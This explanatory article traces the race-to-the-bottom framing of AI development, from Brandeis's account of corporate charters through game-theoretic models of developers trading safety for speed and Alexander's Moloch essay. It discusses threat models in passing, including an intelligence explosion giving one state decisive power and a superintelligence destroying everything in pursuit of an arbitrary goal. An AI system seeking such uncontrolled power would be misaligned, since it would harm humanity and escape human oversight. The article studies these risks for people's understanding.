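# The race-to-the-bottom framing of AI development, 2013–2025

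## What a race to the bottom is, and how the idea reached AI before 2013

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party lowers a standard to keep up with the others, and all end up with a lower standard and no lasting advantage. Economists and lawyers have mostly applied the idea to governments. For example, one state cuts a tax or relaxes a labor law to attract business, and its neighbors do the same to keep theirs.

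Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same idea to the people who build it. On this view, which may be called the race framing, competition makes AI developers sacrifice safety for speed, even when each would prefer that all be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled the idea mathematically, and a year later the blogger Scott Alexander described AI as one of many races to the bottom. The idea later became part of the case for founding two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In most versions, developers are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

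### The trade in corporate charters

The idea comes from American corporate law. A U.S. corporation is chartered by a single state, which need not be the one where it does business. Justice Louis Brandeis told the history of this arrangement in his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a case about a Florida license fee on chain stores. The U.S. Supreme Court had struck down the provision that charged a chain more if its stores were in more than one county. Brandeis disagreed, arguing that a state that could refuse corporations the privilege of local trade could also charge for it. Much of his dissent explains how the states came to grant that privilege so freely.

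States had once been strict about incorporation. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and then at $5 million, and states generally did not let one corporation hold stock in another. Then some of the smaller states, eager for the fees, dropped the safeguards from their laws. Firms sprang up to obtain charters wherever the cost was lowest and the law loosest, and the states advertised too. New York removed its cap in 1890, after companies had begun to leave for New Jersey. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric that copied New Jersey's terms, reasoning that the company would otherwise go there. New York loosened its law again later that year and revised it in 1901. New Jersey still kept its lead for a time. In the first seven months of 1899, 1,336 corporations organized there, with a total authorized capital of more than $2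 billion.

Brandeis wrote, "The race was one not of diligence, but of laxity." That is the closest the dissent's account of the charter trade comes to the phrase "race to the bottom", which later writers often credit to him. The modern debate dates from 1974, when the legal scholar William Cary published "Federalism and Corporate Law: Reflections upon Delaware" in the *Yale Law Journal*. By then Delaware had replaced New Jersey as the favorite place for large companies to incorporate, and Cary wanted national standards that no state could undercut. By 1982 the phrase was familiar enough for another legal scholar, Daniel Fischel, to call an article "The 'Race to the Bottom' Revisited".

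Brandeis argued that the leading industrial states relaxed their limits on corporations because they thought the limits were futile, not because they thought them bad policy. Any company that disliked the limits would incorporate elsewhere. This motive distinguishes a race to the bottom from ordinary deregulation, since the standard falls although the people who set it still believe in it. Anyone who says that AI developers are in such a race therefore has to show that a developer dropped a safeguard because of its rivals and would otherwise have kept it. A weak safeguard is not enough evidence. This motive is hard to establish from outside, and even New York's was mixed, since the state also wanted the revenue.

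People still dispute whether the charter race ran downward. The Cato Institute set out the two positions in 2009. Critics hold that states pander to corporate managers, who choose where to incorporate, by adopting rules that entrench those managers and harm shareholders. Defenders reply that managers must raise money from investors, who care about the rules, so competition produces a "race to the top" (a phrase Anthropic would later use for its own strategy). The two sides disagree about whether the people who choose a low standard bear the consequences.

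Research on other standards has not settled the matter either. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has called the general thesis a myth, partly because governments answer to voters as well as to capital. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found that countries did compete over labor standards, but mainly by enforcing their laws weakly and much less by weakening the laws themselves.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with two developers

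The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard example of how parties can end up with a result that none of them wants. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the AI version, two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose the first developer to finish wins a prize worth 10. If both are careful or both go fast, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, that one is certain to win. A careful winner's AI is safe. A fast winner's AI has a 20% chance of causing an accident, which destroys the prize and makes each developer lose 10, no matter who caused it. The table gives the average result for each developer, with A's first.

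| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A is fast** | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 6 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and −2 by being careful, because a careful A loses the race and still bears the risk of B causing an accident. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful.

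Both developers going fast is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Both being careful is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by going fast instead. A promise to be careful does not change this, because it leaves the payoffs the same. But if some authority could detect a fast developer and fine it more than 4, being careful would become the better choice whatever the other developer did.

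The result depends on the size of the risk, however. If the chance of an accident rises from 20% to 30%, going fast against a careful rival yields only 4, which is less than the 5 from mutual care. (The two payoffs are equal at 25%.) At 30%, the game has two Nash equilibria, one with both developers careful and one with both fast, so it is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer is content to be careful if it can trust the other to do the same. Competition over a dangerous technology is therefore not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. A state that sold lax charters could leave shareholders to bear most of the damage, but a developer that causes a catastrophe suffers it along with everybody else, and enough fear of that can hold a developer back.

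But both sides have to fear the risk to avoid a race. Suppose that A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 30%. A will go fast whatever B does. B knows this, so it compares a payoff of −3 for staying careful with 0.5 for going fast, and goes fast as well.

### Arms races and the intelligence explosion

Arguments of this kind entered the literature on AI risk through the study of arms control. They concerned the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 name for what might happen once machines could improve their own design, with each improvement making the next one easier and human intelligence soon falling far behind. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with that prospect, examined whether governments could slow things down. Some authors had called for regulation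 to buy time for safety work. Shulman reported that enthusiasts for the explosion answered that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another. They were using the mechanism Brandeis had described as an argument against trying to regulate.

The next year, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described the danger more fully in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of an AI "arms race" that might be won by the competitor "most willing to ...", but did not say who the competitors were. The warning takes up part of one sentence in a list of research topics, and they suggested studying methods of international cooperation in response. At the time, the institute mainly hoped to work out how to build an AI with reliably benevolent motives. Its researchers doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive global treaty, because there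 was so much to gain from AI.

In 2011, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong devoted an extended abstract to arms races and intelligence explosions, written for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. They started from the philosopher David Chalmers's point that humanity might be able to produce an intelligence explosion but choose not to. They worried that rival states would find it hard to make that choice.

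The abstract describes a race between states because the prize is military. Shulman and Armstrong were concerned less with robot weapons than with an intelligence explosion, which would speed up the development of everything else. A country slightly behind in drones can still deter its enemies with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a government might run an AI version of the Manhattan Project, gain a few months of sole access to advanced systems, and use them to accelerate its research. Rivals only months behind could then be many generations behind in technology, perhaps far enough for the leader to disarm them safely even if they had nuclear weapons. Leads of this length are not unusual. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union, which came second, had considerable help from espionage.

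The abstract's central claim concerns the other difference from the nuclear case, which is accidents. An accident with advanced AI would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go only to the winner. Each state would therefore get the whole gain from hurrying but bear only part of the expected harm. Shulman and Armstrong thought it very probable that a careful, centralized effort with plenty of time could avoid disaster by abandoning dangerous lines of development for safer ones. A race might not leave enough time for this. They added that the states with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, would be most likely to take the lead.

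They made this conditional, saying the problem arises only "insofar as tradeoffs between speed and safety existed", and tentatively suggested what those trade-offs might be. More computing power would let AI systems run faster or in more copies, which would speed up progress but also make it impossible for people to supervise the work in detail. Systems that had to decide at that pace would need very general methods of decision, which are harder to predict and constrain. These suggestions are plausible, but nobody in 2011 had systems on which to test them.

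Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations indicated that this was extremely improbable. Leaders in the 1940s therefore never had to choose between forgoing a decisive weapon and running a serious risk of destroying the world. Shulman and Armstrong acknowledged that this history is little evidence of how leaders would choose. The central prediction, that states would run such a risk in order to win, therefore rests on reasoning about incentives.

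Their remedy was international agreement, which they thought would be more valuable than nuclear arms control but harder to achieve. It would be more valuable because merely developing such an AI would endanger every state, whereas nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable. It would be harder because a nuclear program needs rare materials and large, conspicuous equipment, while AI research, as they saw it, needed only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member state's territory. Punishment after the fact might also fail, since a state that secretly won the race could be strong enough to ignore sanctions. They saw a possible way out if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, because those powers might then be able to enforce safety rules on everyone else. They also saw a danger in such an advantage,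 since a national monopoly on advanced AI could end in permanent totalitarianism.

The abstract proposed a game-theoretic model in which the risk of catastrophe would depend on the number of competitors, the role of chance in development times, how much speed competitors gained by taking more risk, and how strongly each wanted to be the first to develop safe AI. Armstrong and colleagues published a model of this general kind in 2013, with unnamed "teams" in place of the states.

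A reader had already asked, in a comment beneath the abstract, whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too. The reader mentioned IBM and the Blue Brain project, and joked that "big blue" might be what destroyed humanity.

The suggestion changes the remedy as well as the racers. No government stands above states, so a race between them calls for a treaty and a way to verify compliance. If the racers are companies, a government could set minimum standards for all of them at once, much as Cary wanted Washington to do for corporate law. Later versions of the race framing also differ in who races, what is sacrificed, and what would help.

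## The 2013 model of teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* appeared in October 2013 as an eight-page technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong and colleagues assumed, rather than argued, that advanced AI could cause a disaster, and that this became more likely the more the winning team, which could be a company or a government, skimped on precautions. They asked what makes competing teams skimp.

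### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability c, its skill at building AI, is drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers it, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winning team's level of safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

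If two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and both are completely safe, they score −0.3 and −0.5, and the stronger one wins. If the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.7, it scores −0.2 and wins instead, with a 30% risk of disaster.

µ determines how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is 10, a weak team can rarely make up the difference by being careless. When µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so the least careful one wins.

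A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

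### How far the teams cut safety

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it. Since all the teams are in the same position, the solution is a safety level that no team wants to leave as long as the others keep to it.

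Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one team considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, because it now wins the races it would have lost by less than ε. Each extra win is worth se, because the team would have received 1 − e with probability s if the rival had won, and now receives 1 with practically the same probability. The gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/µ. However, in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway, its AI's chance of failing rises by ε, so the team loses ε/n.

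The teams are in equilibrium when the gain equals the cost, so that se/µ = 1/n. Solving for s gives:

s = µ/(en)

This formula applies when µ is less than en. If µ is at least en, a team that cuts safety below the maximum loses at least as much as it gains, and every team chooses s = 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s in either case.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 from the maximum gains 0.01 and loses 0.005, so it comes out ahead. When both teams reach s = 0.5, the gain from the same cut has shrunk to 0.005, which equals the loss, so they stop cutting. The risk of disaster is then 50%. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it loses only 0.002 from a cut of 0.01. Safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. In this case, extra rivals make the race more dangerous because each team loses less by cutting safety, not because it gains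 more.

Lower enmity reduces the gain from cutting safety. If the two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the gain from cutting 0.01 from full safety is 0.005, the same as the expected loss from the added risk. Both teams stay completely safe, and the risk is zero.

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real developers. But the case with a 50% risk is a race to the bottom in the strict sense. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, while its average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

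Armstrong and colleagues described a "persistent ratchet effect (or race to the bottom)" in which each team repeatedly lowers its precautions slightly until the teams reach equilibrium. They also thought that too many teams might spur a race to the bottom, and that agreements might avoid one. The ratchet is their account of how real teams might reach the equilibrium, though in the mathematical model the teams choose only once. Precautions need not fall to zero, because the value of an extra win (se) falls with them. A team gains less by taking the prize from a rival whose AI would probably have failed.

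### Why it is not a plain prisoner's dilemma

Full safety is an equilibrium in this model whenever µ is at least en, whereas mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two teams with an enmity of 1 will both be completely safe if µ is 2 or more, even without a treaty or regulator, because skill then matters so much that skimping on safety gains a team too little to justify the risk.

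At µ = 1 and e = 1, the game looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, since both teams would prefer full safety but neither keeps to it. Unlike in the dilemma, though, a team's best choice depends on what its rival does. Its best safety level is about 0.82 if the rival is completely safe. If the rival takes no precautions, it is about 0.33 rather than zero, because a win without any safety would be worthless.

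The game also differs from the version of the two-developer example in which careful and fast play were both equilibria. For any given µ, e and n, teams without information have only one safety level that all of them can share in equilibrium, so trust alone cannot move them to a better one. That would require a change in µ, e or n, or an agreement that binds the teams to a level that each would rather undercut.

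### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues then consider a private-information case, in which each team knows only its own capability, and a public-information case, in which each team knows the capability of every team. The table shows the results, where Δ is the gap in capability between the two strongest teams. No safety level can exceed 1.

| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Risk of disaster |
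|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', just the weak ones skimp on safety. For example, with µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that don't know their own capabilities each expect to win half the time, which is enough to keep them completely safe. A team that learns its capability is only 0.5 expects to win a quarter of the time. With less to lose, it cuts its safety to 0.25. The strongest team still wins, but sometimes that team is weak too and has skimped on safety.

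With public information, the safety level the leader can choose, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must cut its own safety to more than Δ below s, so its expected payoff is at most about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. This limit is zero when the teams are tied, however capable they are, and 0.4 when the lead is 0.4 and the enmity is 1.

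The formulas give these risks for some particular cases:

| Teams | µ | e | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The gap between private and public information at µ = 10 arises because the chance of danger falls at different rates as µ grows. Under private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so the chance falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. It falls more slowly under public information, in proportion to 1/µ, because a dangerous race needs only two leaders who are close together.

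The last row is an exception because public information can be safer than private when skill and enmity are both low. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged this in the text, but wrote in the abstract, without qualification, that danger increases the more teams know, which overstates the result. Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases.

Private information also means that adding teams can either raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. At µ = 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

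### The remedies

Most of the remedies follow from the terms in the formulas. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, but that funders might direct research toward approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage. To reduce enmity, they suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, adopting common aims and merging into joint projects. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they wrote. Better relations might also let teams agree on more safety than the equilibrium provides.

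Mergers also help by reducing the number of teams. In the no-information case, enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so merging ten teams into five lowers the risk as much as halving their enmity. If a third team joins a race between two, enmity must fall by a third to keep the risk the same, whatever the new team's intentions.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams share more information when skill matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep their knowledge to themselves. They recognized that secrecy could undermine the trust their other remedies need, and they doubted that anyone could control what teams know to any great extent.

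### What the simplifications hide

The model gives every team the same enmity, though a footnote mentions different enmities as a possible refinement. When enmities differ, a single hostile team can create a risk that the average would hide. Suppose, with no information and µ = 1, that one of two teams has an enmity of 1 and the other has none. The friendly team keeps its safety at the maximum of 1. The hostile team cuts its safety to about 0.82 and wins two races in three, for a disaster risk of 12%. If both teams had the average enmity of 0.5, there would be no risk.

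The teams also cannot decline to build. The model gives payoffs for a success and for a disaster but none if nobody builds the AI, so it cannot show whether the teams would prefer to stop the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that payoff. Two sides each choose to build a superintelligent AI or to pause, and both get 0 if both pause. If one side pauses, the other benefits from building only if the expected gain from victory exceeds the expected loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of doom. Below that threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, which has two equilibria, like the two-developer example at high risk.

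Surprisingly, this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, even though fear of a rival's victory is the usual reason for refusing to pause. The risk that a rival wins does make it dangerous to pause alone. The nine-to-one ratio is only an assumption, and a commenter pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligent AI to defeat aging might value victory much more highly, which would raise the threshold.

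*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes to the opposite extreme. In this 2025 model, a catastrophe hurts every player, but players may regard coming second as infinitely bad, and they then dismantle their safeguards to move faster. In the terms of the 2013 model, this is an enmity far above 1, the case that Armstrong and colleagues left out. The conclusion is unsurprising if coming second is infinitely bad, but that premise needs defending. RAND, an American policy research organization, also modeled the decision as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks, and found that incentives would probably continue to favor acceleration.

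States may also differ in what they stand to gain from a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. If loss of control would be harmful enough, both prefer to pause. Under other conditions, the frontrunner would pause but the laggard still sees more benefit in closing the gap.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As in the 2013 model, more competitors mean more danger. The paper finds that beyond a critical number of competitors, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part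 and hope to win. A firm could in principle withdraw, but withdrawing alone would not protect it.

That critical number also matters for the popular proposal to limit developers' computing power and other resources. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make each firm safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down, and that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances.

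### When a regulator helps

The 2013 model has no one checking on the teams. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added a simple inspector and spread the race over many rounds. Careful developers take precautions that reduce their earnings, and they advance at a speed of 1. Careless ones avoid that loss and advance faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. The inspector may also catch them in any round, and they then earn nothing for that round. Han and colleagues calculated what happens in a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to adopt the strategy of whoever does better. Some are always careful, some are always careless, and others start out careful and then copy their rival's last move.

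When the final prize is close, it is worth far more than what developers earn along the way, and the result depends on how fast careless developers advance and how likely they are to have a setback. Suppose two careless developers reach the prize they share 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, but keep it only if they avoid a setback. Both are then better off being careless as long as the chance of a setback is below 33%.

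Imitation favors carelessness up to a much higher level of risk than that. Two developers of the same kind split the prize equally, but a careless developer takes all of it against a careful one. Careless developers also work 1.5 times as fast. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, being careful does better only when the chance of a setback is above 78%.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers become careless even though they would all be better off being careful. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and conclude that rules against unsafe conduct improve welfare only there. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make developers careful without rules. Below 33%, rules would slow down development that benefits the developers. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where developers are careful voluntarily disappears, because it is more likely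 that some careless developer will win.

The result below 33% depends on Han and colleagues' measure of welfare, the average payoff of the developers. In an extension, they let a setback hit everyone in the race and found the same boundaries when the prize is close, but they still did not count people outside the race. A 30% chance of a setback may be acceptable to a company that would lose its investment, but unacceptable if the setback is a disaster for everyone. The result therefore applies to commercial risks and does not show that regulating catastrophic ones would be harmful.

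When the prize is far off, steady earnings matter more than winning it. Developers who are careful or who imitate others then tend to prevail, and the chance of being caught skimping on safety matters more than speed. By the same measure of welfare, developers can even be too cautious in this case, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging some risk-taking. The case for regulation therefore depends partly on how close developers believe the prize is, and they have reasons to exaggerate how close it is.

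### Leaders, laggards and luck

In the public-information case of the 2013 model, a large lead is always good for safety. The laggard takes fewer precautions than the leader but never wins, so its carelessness does no harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a lead can also be dangerous. In its model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can choose a more capable version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

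If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard holds back and the danger rises only when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance, it cuts corners while still behind, and catching up makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the finish. Those who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may see a short cut as the only way to win. A careless laggard can also push the leader to take more risk by deploying early, to keep its rival from deploying something worse.

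There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. Players in an idealized game are very different from governments or companies, but the experiment at least observed behavior rather than deducing it from payoffs.

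*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that better safety research may not solve the problem. Making a dangerous version of a technology somewhat safer can tempt a state to deploy it instead of a weaker version, and the total risk may go up. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the total risk. They reach that level sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states are already inclined to deploy the dangerous version and making it safer does less to tempt them.

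The 2013 model also assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter called decisiveness, which determines how reliably a lead in performance produces a win. At zero decisiveness, chance alone decides the winner, so states have no reason to sacrifice safety and do not. As decisiveness rises without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

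Luck changes the finding about information. It gives careless laggards a chance of winning, which adds to the risk, but it also makes cutting corners less rewarding. When states know each other's capabilities, the second effect is stronger, especially between close rivals, who have the most reason to cut corners when the slightest lead is decisive. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. The warning against openness therefore applies mainly to races in which small leads are close to decisive, and nobody knows whether AI development is such a race.

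Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their results with historical cases, including the Cold War missile race. In 1957, the Soviet Union boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the U.S. Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans rushed to build their own, then discovered in 1961 that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. On this account, the Americans would have had less reason to hurry if they had known the real numbers. The episode shows how ignorance of a rival's strength can drive a race, but it supports the model only weakly, because the danger was a larger stock of missiles, not an accident caused by neglecting safety.

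They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the opening example of two teams with µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and no information, the risk rises from 50% to 75% if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, because each team's own care then protects it only half as much and so each team takes less care. The original assumption is therefore optimistic if several companies run dangerous experiments during the race.

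*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, makes one of the 2013 remedies, sharing discoveries, part of a bargain. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical knowledge. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, but it can prevent a race under fewer conditions when the rewards for technological dominance are high.

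### Rivals who can watch and respond

The value of information changes again if teams can react to each other, which they cannot do when they choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modeled two firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each advance brings profit but risks ending both firms' earnings forever. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

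If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology beyond the point at which a firm would no longer want to continue even if its rival stood still. Either firm can stop there without fear of being left behind, because the other will see it and stop too. This limit doesn't guarantee safety, since the firms may already have taken considerable risks by then. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

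The firms also need to trust each other to be rational. If each suspects that the other might never stop, and trust is low enough, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can do harm for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

These results are consistent with the 2013 warning because they concern a different kind of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and two teams that find they are evenly matched cut their precautions. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn what their rivals are doing, so one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. A rule requiring companies to report a pause could therefore help, even if publishing a ranking of their capabilities would make things worse.

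Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait so they can learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves. They consider this waiting a failure too, because too few firms then enter.

A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to pause and resume development. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of it. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research once they are level with it. Of these two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when the danger is high. In between, both are equilibria, so two firms in the same circumstances might do either.

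Racing brings extra growth but also extra danger. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and that safety advances at half the speed of racing. Pacing then gives up 5 percentage points of growth a year. If racing carries a constant 5% annual hazard of disaster, racing and pacing are worth the same to each firm, and above 5% both firms would be better off pacing. They may still race, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but the racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

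Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide what they have built. AI companies often have unreleased systems, so Fudenberg and Koh let a firm keep its advances hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices, which increases what it gains by breaking the pace.

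## Moloch and the multipolar trap

The 2013 model described a single kind of race. Nine months later, *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, presented races to the bottom as the common cause of sweatshops, arms races and overpopulation (Alexander, 2014). Moloch is a god associated with child sacrifice in the Hebrew Bible, but Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He asked who perpetuates a system that everyone hates and answered "Moloch", meaning that nobody does. People follow their incentives and together produce something that none of them wanted.

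### How the trap works

A multipolar trap is a situation in which many competitors must each sacrifice something they value or be displaced by those who do. In Alexander's account, people competing for something, such as profit, get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, the competitors are about where they started relative to one another, but without what they gave up. The process then repeats with another value.

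One of Alexander's fourteen examples is a prisoner's dilemma among 1,000 fish farms on a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses only $1, earning $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice and switch theirs off too, until profits fall back to zero.

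In another example, rats reach an empty island with plenty of food and at first have time to make art. They multiply until food runs short, and then a sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging loses fewer of its members in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art. The fish farmers choose to pollute because it pays, but a trap can work without such a choice, even on competitors who would never compromise. The rats that refuse to give up art die out, and the others' descendants take their place.

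Alexander's fourteen examples include cancer, military spending and governments that compete to offer low taxes and light regulation, but not AI development. He considered the first ten all races to the bottom, though he remarked that the competition between governments had "stolen the name". In the other four, which include education and corporate welfare, a constraint such as social stigma limits the competition, so people waste resources without racing to the bottom.

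Alexander's claim is stronger than the 2013 model's. Teams in the model usually stop cutting precautions before reaching zero, while Alexander expected sufficiently intense competition to continue until the competitors had given up everything they could. This outcome is plausible when the damage falls mostly on others, as with a fish farmer who bears $1 of the $1,000 in damage his farm causes. It is less plausible when a careless competitor would be among the main victims.

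### What restrains it, and what technology changes

Alexander named four restraints to explain why people still have so much that they value when traps are so common. The first is spare resources, which leave competitors room for things that don't help them compete. He compared the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who starved his slaves to save money would get less work out of them, so beyond some point more cruelty isn't profitable. Markets and elections also help, because companies have to attract customers and workers, and politicians have to attract voters. Finally, people can coordinate by agreeing on rules and punishing anyone who breaks them, as governments do with laws and students do by shunning cheaters.

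Alexander expected technology to weaken all of these, because it creates new chances to trade a value for an advantage. Suppose coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes customers sick. Until customers find out, growers who use it will outcompete those who don't, even though the market is supposed to reward serving customers. If robots learn to pick coffee, growers no longer need to offer wages that attract workers. If robots replaced people in every job, those people would have little money, so companies would have little reason to please them as customers either. Better propaganda could do similar damage to elections. Digital minds that could copy themselves could multiply much faster than rats and use up any spare resources.

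He was less certain about coordination, since the internet also helps people organize. But rules work only if the people enforcing them have most of the power, and nobody could enforce rules on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

### A superintelligence to end the traps

Alexander thought that without an extraordinary effort, these trends would end in one of two ways. Someone might build a superintelligence that would destroy everything else in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. Or digital copies of human minds might compete until they had given up art, love and finally consciousness. He took the second possibility from the economist Robin Hanson, who later wrote a reply.

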